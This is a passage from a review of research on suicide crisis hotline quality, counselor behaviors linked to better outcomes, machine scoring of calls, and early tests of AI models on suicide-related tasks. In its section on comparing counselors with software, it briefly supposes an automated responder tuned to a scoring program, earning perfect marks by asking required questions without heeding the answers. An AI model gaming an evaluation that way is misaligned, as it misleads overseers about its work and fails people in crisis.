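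The Boston Globe reported the worst calls in an article that Grohol (2007) discussed in *A Study of Suicide Hotlines*. According to the Globe, 15.5% of the 1,431 calls fell below minimum standards for assessing suicide risk and counseling the caller. Counselors left 72 callers on hold until they hung up, screamed at or were rude to callers 76 times, and told four callers that they might as well kill themselves. When one man mentioned that he had thought of using a gun, the counselor didn't ask whether he had one with him. He did, and it went off during the call, but the shot missed him.

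The same raters judged that counselor and caller had good initial rapport on 81% of calls. By the end, 49% of callers seemed less helpless and 40% more hopeful, and any changes in callers' emotional state were for the better. Brian Mishara, who led the research, told the Globe that the good centers were "doing an excellent job." But a counselor could be kind to a caller and leave him calmer without finding out that he had pills within reach.

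Mishara and colleagues found that centers varied greatly in both the kind of help they gave and its quality. Most directors said that their center followed either nonjudgmental listening or a more active problem-solving approach, but their answers were unrelated to what their counselors did on the phone. The researchers had promised the centers anonymity, which may have been necessary to gain access. As a result, the public saw only average results, and callers and funders could not learn which centers were failing.

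### When callers had already acted

Counselors also differed in how they responded to attempts in progress. Gould, Lake and colleagues cite two findings from 2007 in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*. At eight centers, counselors began an active rescue in 37.9% of cases in which the caller had done something to kill themselves just before phoning, and the response varied considerably between centers. In the audit of 14 centers, raters heard 33 calls with an attempt in progress. Counselors were known to have sent emergency services on six, and on eight the caller changed their mind about the attempt. On the other 19, the raters heard nothing that reduced the danger.

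Some of those 19 calls may have ended better than they sounded, and some callers hung up before anyone could trace them. With only 33 calls, the underlying rate of rescue could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. But the small sample doesn't excuse another case the Globe describes, in which a counselor hung up on a caller who had overdosed and passed out.

The Lifeline responded with two sets of rules. The risk assessment standards took effect in 2007 and introduced the four headings that counselors still use: desire, intent, capability and buffers. Under a separate policy that followed, risk is imminent when the counselor believes that the caller would probably seriously harm himself if nobody acted. A caller may show this by expressing a desire and an intent to die while having the capability to carry it out. Desire alone does not meet this test, since it is common among people who call.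 If desire comes with only one of the other two, buffers such as a close friend may determine whether the risk is imminent, but they may make no difference when all three are present.

This scheme gives counselors a workable way to think under pressure. But it rested on a psychological theory of suicide, and Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether these factors identify who is at imminent risk. An automated responder that applied the policy perfectly would be following expert opinion and might not predict suicide attempts.

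The policy also tells counselors to use the least invasive measure that will keep the caller alive. To see what they did in practice, Gould and colleagues asked counselors at eight centers to fill in a form after every call on which they judged the risk imminent. Between February and September 2012, 132 counselors reported on 491 such calls. A call could involve more than one measure.

| What the counselor reported | Share of 491 calls |
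|---|---|
| Caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe | 76.4% |
| Caller agreed to act to reduce the risk at once, such as by working on a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Risk fell enough that no rescue was needed | 39.1% |
| Caller agreed to involve a relative, friend or other third party | 25.5% |
| Counselor sent emergency services without consent | 24.6% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
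| Caller agreed to get rid of the means | 13.2% |

Counselors reported obtaining some cooperation on three-quarters of their most dangerous calls. If those reports are accurate, they were doing difficult work well, but nobody listened in to check. Each counselor also decided what counted as imminent risk, so one who failed to notice the danger would not have filled in a form. The audit caught such failures because its raters made their own judgments. The 2012 figures therefore cannot show that practice had improved since 2007. An automated responder's own record of the risks it detected would likewise omit any it missed.

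### California, seven years later

In the spring and summer of 2014, two RAND raters monitored 241 calls at ten California hotlines. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) reports that counselors asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, 25% about recent suicidal thoughts and 21% about past attempts. The Lifeline's guidelines at the time called for all three questions on every call, but at most 21% of callers were asked all three.

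The 69% is higher than the 49% in the older audit and may reflect the new standards, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The centers were different, and some did not belong to the Lifeline. The California counselors also knew that someone might be listening, which probably made them more careful and may have raised the figure.

Caller distress fell on just under half of the calls and mostly stayed the same on the others. About 30% of callers needed a referral to another service, and raters judged the referral limited for half of them. Often this was hardly the counselor's fault, because the resource guide was out of date or the town had no suitable clinic. An automated responder could search a directory faster, but that would not help callers in towns without a suitable clinic.

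*Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines in California* (Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues, 2016) also found differences between centers. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one center to 57% at another, and how often counselors asked about suicide varied considerably. Callers to Lifeline members were more likely than callers to other centers to be less distressed by the end of the call.

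With so few calls per center, some of this spread is noise. If 21% of callers at every center were thinking of suicide, matching the overall rate, samples of 24 calls would typically range from about 5% to 37%. One center's rate was 57%, well outside that range, so the centers served different mixes of callers. Differences in how counselors behaved are harder to interpret. One rater scored 180 of the calls and the other scored 61, mostly at different centers, so a center may look worse because its rater was stricter.

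Both monitoring studies predate 988. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* notes that quality requirements for crisis lines have increased since 988 launched, and practice may well be better now. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable national audit since the launch, so anyone comparing an automated responder with today's counselors would first have to measure the counselors' performance.

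### Scoring recorded calls by machine

Software could make that measurement much cheaper. Protocall Services, which answers calls for hundreds of organizations, including calls to 988, was taking more than 1,000 calls a day in 2023. The company concedes in *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023) that serious errors, such as failing to ask about suicide, can go unnoticed even with supervision. With $2.1 million from the National Institute of Mental Health, Protocall joined with the Seattle software company Lyssn to build a program that reviews recordings after the call. When it announced the grant, Lyssn (2023) cited research from 2007 showing that counselors seldom assessed suicide risk.

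To build the program, Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) had human coders label each of the 193,257 statements in 476 crisis calls according to whether it contained a particular part of a risk assessment. They trained a language model on some of these calls and tested it on others. The model's agreement with the coders on whether a statement contained any risk assessment was 98% as high as the coders' agreement with one another.

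The 98% figure is a ratio, not the share of judgments the model got right. For specific elements of the assessment, the researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's detections that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The average was 0.86 for whole calls and 0.66 for single statements. Suppose counselors asked about past attempts on 100 calls. A model with an F1 of 0.86 might flag 100 calls, 86 of them correctly, missing 14 calls where the counselor asked and wrongly crediting 14 where the counselor didn't. This is accurate enough to identify a center where hardly anyone asks, but too error-prone to justify disciplining a counselor over one call. Four of the researchers hold shares in Lyssn, three of them as founders, and another works for Protocall, so an independent check would be useful.

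Newer studies have used general-purpose language models to score written conversations. In *Beyond Reflection* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini sorted counselors' messages by strategy. Its labels agreed with those of two crowd workers about as well as the workers' labels agreed with each other (0.71 and 0.69, against 0.67, on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). On the client's level of distress, its agreement with the workers was slightly lower than their agreement with each other (0.61 and 0.65, against 0.68). Crowd workers are a modest standard, since they may miss what an experienced crisis supervisor would notice.

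*Adapting from Downturns* (2026) addresses a harder problem, judging how well a crisis conversation ended. The researchers used a small open model from Google to score each ending from 1 to 5, based on signs in the last six turns such as gratitude and relief or continued distress. They checked the scores partly by asking people which of two conversations had ended better, but they used only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which are the easy cases. The score also rewards a polite goodbye, even though a texter who has decided to die may thank the counselor warmly to end the conversation.

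Machine scoring can cover every call, but it also makes the ethical problem less visible. Stephen O'Connor, who heads suicide prevention research at the National Institute of Mental Health, told WKBW for *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help* that callers would not know about the technology because it does not affect the call. This is reassuring about the conversation itself, as he intended, but callers cannot object to a company's software analyzing what they said during a crisis unless the center tells them about it.

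Protocall's counselors have since taken part in a trial registered as *Voice-Based AI to Scale Evaluation of Crisis Counseling in 988 Rollout*, which enrolled 81 participants and finished in October 2025. According to Syfrah's description, the researchers took baseline measurements for four weeks, then randomly assigned counselors either to 12 weeks of feedback from the software or to their usual supervision. The researchers do not appear to have published results.

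### Which counselors to compare with

These findings change what "as good as a counselor" can mean. The training manual describes someone who asks every caller about suicide, follows up about access to lethal means and stays patient throughout. Counselors rarely do all of this on a real shift. An automated responder that fell short of the manual might still do better than the counselor who would have answered. Holding it to a standard that counselors do not meet could deny callers an improvement.

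But an average does not show which callers would gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all calls go to weak centers, where 26% of calls fall below minimum standards, and half go to strong centers, where 5% do. The average is 15.5%, as in the audit. An automated responder that failed on 10% of calls would beat that average. It would cut failures per 1,000 calls from 260 to 100 at the weak centers, but raise them from 50 to 100 at the strong ones. Because callers do not choose their center, those who would have reached a strong one would be worse off and would not know it. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the responder with strong and weak centers separately, and adjust for the share of each center's callers who are suicidal.

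The monitoring form would need changes before anyone used it to compare human counselors with software. One item checks whether the counselor fell asleep during the call, and software would always get full marks on it. Raters scoring rapport are told to consider whether the counselor was "authentic and genuine," which they could hardly judge in a machine. The form also has no item for faults that a language model is more prone to, such as inventing a clinic's phone number or agreeing with a caller's hopeless account of his life. With automatic scoring, a vendor could also tune its responder to the scoring program. The responder could then earn a perfect score by asking every required question, even if it took no useful account of the answers.

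### Whether bad calls justify automation

An automated system would ask about suicide on every call if its designers required it to, and it would not scream at callers. These are real advantages over some of the counselors in the 2007 audit, but they don't show that the system would handle the rest of the call better. Asking about suicide is the easiest part of the job to automate, and what a counselor does after the caller says yes is much harder to score.

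It is also the easiest part to fix without replacing anyone. A prompt on the counselor's screen costs very little. The randomized trial of suicide intervention training indicated that training can do more than improve compliance. Monitoring lets supervisors correct specific problems. At one Maine center, the clinical director asked supervisors to listen to about one crisis call in ten, although some senior staff found this "Orwellian."

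However, training has already had years to work. The standards required network centers to assess risk properly by September 2007, but seven years later counselors at the California hotlines were still not asking almost a third of callers whether they were thinking of suicide. A supporter of automation may reasonably doubt that another round of training will close the gap, particularly at short-staffed centers. The trial at Protocall could help settle this because it tests whether regular feedback changes what counselors do when ordinary supervision has not.

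A center deciding how to spend its money should therefore compare an automated responder both with its current counselors and with the counselors it could have if it spent the same amount on better training and regular feedback. The responder might do better than the first group but worse than the second. If one center keeps failing, the network can, without using AI, send that center's calls to a better one, provided it also pays for the extra counselors to answer them.

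## Which counselor behaviors go with better outcomes

Crisis centers need to know which counselor behaviors help callers so they can improve their calls. Designers of automated responders need to know too, because software can copy some behaviors more easily than others. Most researchers have observed how counselors behave and checked which behaviors go with improvement. Their results broadly favor warmth and joint problem-solving, but these correlations don't establish that either behavior causes better outcomes.

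### Listening and directing on 617 calls

In the late 1980s, people at Montreal's suicide prevention center disagreed about whether to teach volunteers a particular way of talking to callers. Brian Mishara, who advised the center as a volunteer, found no study comparing styles, so he set one up. *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997) covers 617 calls from 263 suicidal people to the Montreal center and a smaller one in Sherbrooke.

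The centers did not allow recording, so five graduate students listened to the calls and sorted the volunteers' 66,953 responses into 20 categories in real time. When two of them coded the same call, they agreed on 86% of responses. In an average call, 34% of responses were brief signs of acceptance, such as "I see" or "go on." Another 26% were questions that steered or investigated, and 15% gave information, suggestions or advice.

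A statistical program sorted the calls into two styles by similarity. On 391 calls, volunteers relied more on acceptance, approval and unfinished sentences for the caller to complete. Mishara and Daigle called this style "Rogerian," after the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose form of therapy depends on listening without steering. On the other 226 calls, volunteers asked more questions and gave more advice, a style they called "directive." The labels fit only loosely, since reflecting back what a person has said is a classic Rogerian technique but was more common on the directive calls.

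The researchers measured three outcomes. Observers rated the caller's depressed mood from 1 to 5 at the start and end of the call. The volunteers rated urgency, the likelihood of a suicide attempt within two days, from 1 to 9. The researchers recorded whether the caller and volunteer made a "contract," in which the caller agreed not to attempt suicide and to take some further step, such as calling back.

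| Result of the call | Rogerian style | Directive style |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood fell | 16% | 10% |
| Urgency fell | 28% | 25% |
| Caller and volunteer made a contract | 72% | 61% |
| Caller hung up before the end | 11% | 20% |

These differences are modest. Depressed mood fell by an average of 0.20 points on the Rogerian calls and 0.08 on the directive ones, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It did not change on 85% of all calls. The difference in urgency could easily be due to chance. Among people who did not call repeatedly, more Rogerian responses went with a larger fall in urgency and more contracts, but this was not true among frequent callers.

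The style of a call also depends partly on the caller. If a caller gives one-word answers and hangs up after three minutes, the volunteer has few chances to say "go on", so the record will be mostly questions and the call will look directive however patient the volunteer was. The researchers got much the same result when they repeated the grouping without calls of a minute or less, but this removes only the most extreme cases. In their main comparisons, they also treated each call as independent, although the average caller contributed more than two.

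Even the most Rogerian calls were quite directive, because volunteers at both centers had to assess the danger and try to reach a contract. The study therefore offers some support for listening more within a structured call. Mishara and Daigle warn against using it to argue for listening alone, and note that volunteers need to be very direct with a caller who is holding a gun.

### Empathy without active listening

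Mishara and other colleagues studied the question again using the 1,431 calls that raters had scored in the audit of 14 US centers. Empathy and respect were associated with improvement during the call. So were two broader scales, one covering a supportive approach and good contact with the caller, and the other covering collaborative problem-solving. The researchers built these scales with factor analysis, which groups items that tend to rise and fall together. Active listening was not related to better outcomes.

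It seems odd that empathy goes with better outcomes when active listening does not. *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises* (Cox, Wojcik and colleagues, 2021) explains that active listening in this research means using empathy and reflection to help people find their own resources and make their own plans. In collaborative problem-solving, the counselor gathers information about the person and the problem to suggest possible plans. A likely explanation for the odd result is that a counselor can use listening techniques without conveying much interest. "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed" can be a sign of understanding or a stock phrase, and the Oregon texters who compared their counselors to customer service bots had presumably received stock phrases.

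Problem-solving may have been linked to better outcomes partly because of how the researchers defined improvement. One sign of improvement was that the caller seemed less confused and more decided about what to do next. Joiner and colleagues report this for 52.3% of callers. A call that produces a plan will tend to score well on that measure even if the caller never follows it.

These associations were statistically significant but not necessarily strong. With 1,431 calls, a correlation of 0.06 would be statistically significant, but a behavior with that correlation would account for less than half of one percent of the variation in outcomes. The people who scored the counselors also heard how the callers reacted, so a rater who likes a counselor may judge the caller to be calmer, or may rate the counselor as empathic because the caller relaxed.

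### Listening first, planning later

Listening went with better outcomes in the Quebec study, and problem-solving did in the US one. Cox and colleagues suggest that each approach may suit a different point in a conversation. They coded what the counselor did in each turn of 269 online crisis chats with suicidal adults who were using a service for the first time. They also judged whether each chat ended well. A chat was "resolved" if, for example, the person's distress or suicidal thinking had clearly eased. It was "unresolved" if neither had eased, if the person refused a referral or said the chat was no help, or if they left despite the counselor's protests.

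On average, 64% of what counselors wrote was active listening and 36% was problem-solving. The overall balance was similar in the 202 resolved chats (37% problem-solving) and the 67 unresolved ones (33%), but it changed differently over the course of the chat. Counselors began both kinds of chat mostly listening, then moved toward problem-solving by about 0.9 percentage points per turn, or about 28 points over an average chat of 31 turns. This shift slowed in the middle of the resolved chats and then continued, whereas in the unresolved chats it slowed and then reversed, so that counselors were moving back toward listening by the end.

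This is a plausible account of a good conversation, since very distressed people usually want someone to understand the problem before offering to fix it. However, the reversal may result from failure rather than cause it. If a person refused a suggestion to go to the hospital, a sensible counselor would stop pushing and go back to listening, and the researchers would count the refused referral toward an unresolved chat. Counselors who kept making suggestions in those chats might have done worse.

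The study also left out chats shorter than 30 minutes, which probably include many of the people who gave up on the chat. The researchers classed everything a counselor did as either listening or problem-solving, so more of one meant less of the other, and they could not test whether the best counselors do more of both.

### How 437 callers rated their counselors

Observers can only guess how a caller experienced a conversation. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers in 2020 and 2021 and asked them to rate how much the counselor had done each of twelve things, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). They added up the ratings to form three scales.

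- Connection (0 to 15) asked whether the counselor was welcoming, helped the caller explore their feelings, empathized and made them feel less alone, took the time to listen, and seemed distracted or uninterested (scored in reverse).
- Collaborative problem-solving (0 to 9) asked whether the counselor helped with the problem, treated the caller as a partner in finding ways to cope, and empowered them.
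- Safety work (0 to 12) asked whether the counselor helped the caller talk about suicide, judged the danger accurately, helped find ways to stay safe, and helped the caller connect with reasons for living.

Higher scores on all three scales went with fewer suicidal thoughts in the days after the call. The researchers report this as an odds ratio, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suicidal thoughts returned for 40.8% of these callers, so the average odds were 0.408 ÷ 0.592, or 0.69. The odds ratio for connection was 0.76, meaning that each extra point went with 24% lower odds. For a caller with average odds, one more point would correspond to odds of 0.52, or a 34% chance instead of 41%. For problem-solving and safety work, the odds ratio was 0.87 per point, which would correspond to a chance of about 37% for the same caller.

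A point does not mean the same thing on each scale, so the odds ratios per point do not show that connection matters most. So few callers gave low ratings that the researchers merged the lowest scores before the analysis. They combined connection scores from 0 to 12, which left four levels, while the other two scales kept eight. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top therefore takes three steps for connection and seven for the others. The odds ratio for the full range is the ratio for one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

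| Scale | Steps from lowest to highest level | Odds ratio per step | Odds ratio from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 3 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 7 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Safety work | 7 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Measured this way, connection has the weakest association of the three. That ranking isn't reliable either, because the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, and the lowest level covers a different range of scores on each scale. Scores for problem-solving and safety work were also correlated (0.71), so a counselor who scored well on one usually scored well on the other, and these figures cannot separate their effects.

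Another limitation is that nearly everyone rated their counselor highly. The average score for connection was 13.85 out of 15, and even the lowest of the four merged levels included callers who had given a 12. The study therefore mainly compares very good connection with perfect connection, and tells us almost nothing about callers who find their counselor cold. If callers gave an automated responder an average of 8 for connection, nobody could use these results to predict how much worse those callers would do.

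About 73% of callers said they and the counselor had made a plan for staying safe after the call, and 67% had one for any future crisis. Of those with a plan for a future crisis, 73.4% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those without one. Callers with either kind of plan were also more likely to say the call had helped a lot. But neither kind of plan was related to whether suicidal thoughts came back.

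This does not count heavily against safety plans. The analysis did not cover whether people act on suicidal thoughts that return, which is the natural test of a plan. The estimate is also imprecise. The odds ratio for recurring thoughts was 0.86 for a future plan (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.36), so the data are consistent with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm.

About half of callers received a referral for mental health care, but receiving one was not related to any of the three outcomes: recurring thoughts, feeling that the call had stopped them, or finding the call helpful. Two weeks after the call, many people would still have been waiting for an appointment, so the referral could not yet be expected to help them.

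### Callers at imminent risk

The interviews left out callers for whom the counselor sent emergency services. The 491 imminent-risk calls from 2012 include such cases, but all the information about the calls came from the counselors. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) asked the counselors to rate how engaged each caller had been, and compared the 351 calls rated high in engagement with the 121 rated low.

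| What happened on the call | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe | 87.2% | 49.6% |
| Counselor intervened without the caller's agreement | 18.2% | 53.7% |
| Risk fell enough that no rescue was needed | 47.3% | 19.0% |

Callers with high engagement were less than twice as likely to cooperate as those with low engagement (87.2% against 49.6%), even though the odds ratio in the first row is 9.17. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an event is common. The odds of cooperation were about 6.8 with high engagement and 1.0 with low, a ratio of roughly 7. The published figure is higher because it also accounts for differences between centers and counselors.

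The association between engagement and cooperation is partly circular. A counselor will naturally describe a caller as more engaged if he has just agreed to hand his pills to a neighbor than if he has refused everything. Callers also differed at the start of the call. The researchers found four typical profiles. In the lowest-risk group, 97% of callers were highly engaged and 4% had an attempt in progress. In the highest-risk group, 36% were highly engaged and 36% had an attempt in progress. Engagement still predicted cooperation after the researchers adjusted for four characteristics of the caller, including whether an attempt was under way and whether the caller was drunk. This makes it less likely that differences in risk explain the whole association, but the counselors had also supplied the information used in the adjustment.

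A caller who agrees to let the center send emergency services can help them reach him by saying where he is and unlocking the door. On 99 calls, the caller had already begun an attempt. The caller agreed to emergency services on 30 of those calls, and the counselor sent help without agreement on 47.

Counselors' education, clinical licenses and years of experience made no clear difference. Paid staff obtained cooperation on 81% of calls, and volunteers on 59%. Regular practice may explain the gap, but the two groups' weekly hours overlapped so little that the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of being paid.

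### How easy calls and grateful callers mislead

Suppose one counselor works weekday mornings and another works Saturday nights. If the morning callers are sober and have friends nearby, they will probably engage more and end the call in a better state. The morning counselor will then look warmer and more effective, even if the two are equally skilled. All the studies so far are open to this problem to some degree, because none of them controlled who spoke to whom or how the counselor behaved.

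The same problem can hide a real benefit of referrals. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 77% of higher-risk callers received a referral, compared with 49% of lower-risk callers. Suppose each group has 100 callers, and a referral lowers any caller's chance of suicidal thoughts in the following weeks by five percentage points.

| Invented example | Chance of thoughts without a referral | Chance with a referral | Number referred |
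|---|---|---|---|
| 100 higher-risk callers | 55% | 50% | 77 |
| 100 lower-risk callers | 30% | 25% | 49 |

About 40% of the 126 callers with a referral would have suicidal thoughts again, compared with about 38% of the 74 without one. The referrals had helped everyone who got one, but simply comparing the two groups would make them look useless or slightly harmful. Similarly, among the 437 suicidal callers in the interview study, 50.3% of those already seeing a mental health professional had suicidal thoughts again, compared with 32.6% of the others, but it would be a mistake to blame the treatment for the difference.

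Gratitude can also distort the ratings. A caller who has had a good two weeks may rate the counselor highly on everything, including things the counselor barely did. Gould and colleagues accept that callers who found the call helpful would tend to rate the counselor well, and they put more weight on the link between the ratings and recurring thoughts. But callers already knew whether the thoughts had come back when they rated the counselor, so the outcome could also have influenced the rating.

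Their own figures suggest that general satisfaction plays some part. The next table gives the odds ratios for all three outcomes, with those for recurring thoughts inverted so that a higher number always means a better result.

| Scale, per step | No suicidal thoughts since the call | Call did a lot to stop them | Call helped a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.09 |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 1.15 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
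| Safety work | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.55 |

On every scale, the association is strongest for the question closest to asking whether the caller was pleased and weakest for the question about what happened afterwards. If the scales measured separate skills, one might also expect safety work to stand out on the question about being stopped from suicide, but it does not. Either a general good impression of the counselor or a real effect that fades over two weeks would produce this pattern, and the interviews cannot distinguish between them.

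### The ASIST trial

Randomization solves the problem of easy callers, because chance decides which kind of counselor each caller gets. The strongest evidence on counselor behavior comes from *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2013), a randomized trial that Gould, Cross and colleagues ran at 17 Lifeline centers. It tested ASIST, a course on how to help someone who is thinking about suicide. Counselors in the comparison group had only their own center's standard training.

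The trial used a dynamic wait-listed design. An ordinary waiting-list trial has one early group and one late group, but *Dynamic wait-listed designs for randomized trials* proposes randomly assigning participants to one of several start times. Everyone still gets the training, which suits crisis centers because few would volunteer for a study that might deny their counselors a useful course. Staggering the start times also makes a change that affects all centers at once, such as a recession that makes callers more desperate, less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the training.

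Raters scored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. They did not know the counselor's training or center, according to LivingWorks (2016), the company that sells ASIST. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) reports that callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counselors were significantly more likely to be less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call.

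The raters also found that the trained counselors kept callers on the line longer. They were more likely to explore the caller's reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, and to discuss friends or relatives who might help. LivingWorks adds that they were quicker to take up a caller's hints and connect them with thoughts of suicide. But they were no more likely than other counselors to let callers talk about their feelings, build rapport or show empathy. They also didn't ask more often about suicide plans or past attempts, which both groups too often failed to do.

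The trial is good evidence that changing what counselors do can change how callers feel by the end of a call. It is weaker evidence about which changes mattered, because it randomized the course as a whole and not the separate behaviors. Exploring reasons for living might have made callers more hopeful. But the calls were also longer, and another ten minutes on the phone might have calmed people whatever the counselor talked about. A caller who is starting to feel better may also stay on the line longer and be more willing to discuss her reasons for living. LivingWorks goes well beyond the evidence when it says the study has proved the unique features of its program effective.

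Callers did better with trained counselors even though raters heard no more empathy from them than from untrained counselors. The subject of the conversation may have an effect separate from the counselor's warmth. The untrained counselors may also have already been warm, which left little room for improvement. Or the raters may have missed a real difference. When two RAND raters later scored the same California calls, their agreement on empathy was only moderate.

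The trial also included only 17 centers, so the groups could have differed by chance more than the number of calls suggests. Raters who heard a counselor ask at length about reasons for living may have guessed that she had taken the course. They judged callers' state only during the call, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasted until the next day. The trial tested an earlier edition of ASIST, not the later one that LivingWorks argues would do even better.

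The 2012 reports on imminent-risk calls showed no sign that ASIST training made cooperation more likely (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.44). This is only weak evidence against the trial's findings, because counselors without the training handled just 49 of the 491 calls, and most of those counselors had learned another method of safety planning.

### Patterns in thousands of text conversations

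Text services keep a record of every conversation, so researchers can use software to study far more conversations than raters could review. Cox and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Althoff and colleagues analyzed counselors' text conversations, mostly with people who were not suicidal. As the conversations went on, the counselors' language moved from exploring the problem toward solving it, much as in the resolved chats.

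Other analyses track the language of the person seeking help. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* sorted 6,207 sessions by how the emotional tone of people's messages changed. The tone worsened and then recovered in 63% of sessions, improved steadily in 19%, and worsened in 18%. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* reports a similar but milder pattern. When the researchers divided each chat into nine overlapping parts, negative language rose slightly from the first part to the second and then declined.

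Tone can dip early in a good conversation, since people may begin politely and describe their worst problems only once they trust the counselor. A scoring program that checked tone a few minutes in would give lower scores to counselors who got people to open up, and a responder that learned to avoid the dip might do so by steering away from painful subjects.

Whether a session deteriorates also depends on the person seeking help. Compared with people whose tone dipped and recovered, those whose sessions deteriorated were more likely to report suicidal thoughts (odds ratio 1.28) and much more likely to leave early (odds ratio 9.76). Some presumably left because the conversation was going badly. Others may have left during a dip from which they would have recovered, and their sessions look like failures only because they left early. Either way, a counselor who gets more of these people would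 appear to be worse at her job.

Text lines can provide better evidence of cause and effect without a trial. If a line assigns each new texter to whichever counselor is free, the assignment is largely random. Researchers could measure a counselor's habits in her past conversations, such as how often she asks what the person has already tried, and then compare how new texters do with her and with other counselors on the same shift. Because her habits were measured earlier, an easy conversation with a new texter could not make her look skilled. The comparison would not isolate the effect of a single habit, because a counselor who asks good questions may also reply faster or make fewer mistakes. It would also fail if supervisors sent the hardest cases to the best counselors.

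### What words can do and what may take a person

An automated responder could reproduce many of these behaviors, because they consist mostly of choosing what to say and when. It could listen before turning to planning, ask what has kept the caller alive, point out that the caller seems ambivalent, and suggest two or three next steps to choose from. The ASIST trial gives the best reason to think such content matters, because the training changed what counselors talked about but not how warm they were rated.

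Other behaviors may help because of who performs them. One item on the connection scale asks whether the counselor helped the caller feel less alone. The counselor's words might do this by themselves, or only if the caller believes that somebody means them. A counselor also gives up something by staying on the line for 40 minutes, and the caller may take this as proof that she matters to someone. Software can stay on the line indefinitely without anyone giving up much, so the same 40 minutes may mean less to her.

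In the Quebec study, callers made contracts, or promises, on 68% of calls, and follow-up records showed that they kept about four-fifths of them. At the Sherbrooke center, volunteers phoned every caller afterwards to ask whether they had kept their promises. Some people may keep a promise because the plan is good, and others because they don't want to let down the person who will call.

| Behavior | What the words could provide | What a person might add |
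|---|---|---|
| Exploring reasons for living | Good questions and follow-up | The sense that someone cares about the answer |
| Reflecting feelings | An accurate summary | The knowledge that somebody has understood |
| Giving the caller time | A long, unhurried conversation | Time that someone chose to spend |
| Agreeing on a plan | Realistic steps and real choices | A promise to someone who will call back |

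The right-hand column is conjecture. All of these studies used human counselors, so none of them separated the effect of the words from the effect of having a person say them.

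## How AI systems handle people in crisis

Researchers have tested AI systems on tasks that range from scoring other people's replies to talking with users at risk of suicide. There is less evidence on tasks that more closely resemble a real crisis call. Most studies used general-purpose chatbots without special instructions for crisis work. New models appear every few months, so each result applies only to models from the time of the study.

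### Marking a counselor's replies

People who train to help suicidal patients sometimes take a test called the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, or SIRI-2. It presents 24 remarks from an imaginary patient, each followed by possible replies from two helpers. If the patient says that nobody cares whether he is alive, for example, one helper remarks that he sounds isolated and the other asks why he thinks so. The person taking the test rates all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance between those ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

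In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave the test to three models in June and July 2024 and compared the results with people's scores in earlier studies.

| Who took the test | SIRI-2 score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US master's-level counselors, after training | 41.0 |
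| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced volunteers at a Belgian suicide line | 47.5 |
| US school staff, before training | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

Two of the three models scored better than the crisis line volunteers, the group most like the counselors an automated responder would replace. The comparison is rough, because the human scores come from different countries and decades. The test also dates from 1997, so it may have been in the models' training data.

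All three models rated the replies too highly. ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did. Across all 48, its ratings were 0.87 points too high on average, or about 42 points in total, which accounts for most of its score of 45.7. It ranked the replies much as the experts did (a correlation of 0.93) but rated too many of them as acceptable. This leniency hardly matters if a program only has to pick the better of two drafts, but it matters a great deal if the program decides whether a draft is safe to send.

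McBain and colleagues point out that judging replies to a suicidal person is a different skill from talking with one. In RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), McBain warned that the AI models "aren't replacements for crisis lines or professional care."

HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes another study, in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and none of the three ever gave a direct answer to a very high-risk one. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. The study graded the risk of the questions rather than of the people asking them, but this weakness is relevant to crisis lines, where many callers are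 neither clearly safe nor clearly about to act.

### Single replies rated by onlookers

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI can sound more caring than a crisis counselor. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of someone's experience and, for each one, compared a reply from a person with one from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. In the third and fourth experiments, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis service who were trained to answer distress calls.

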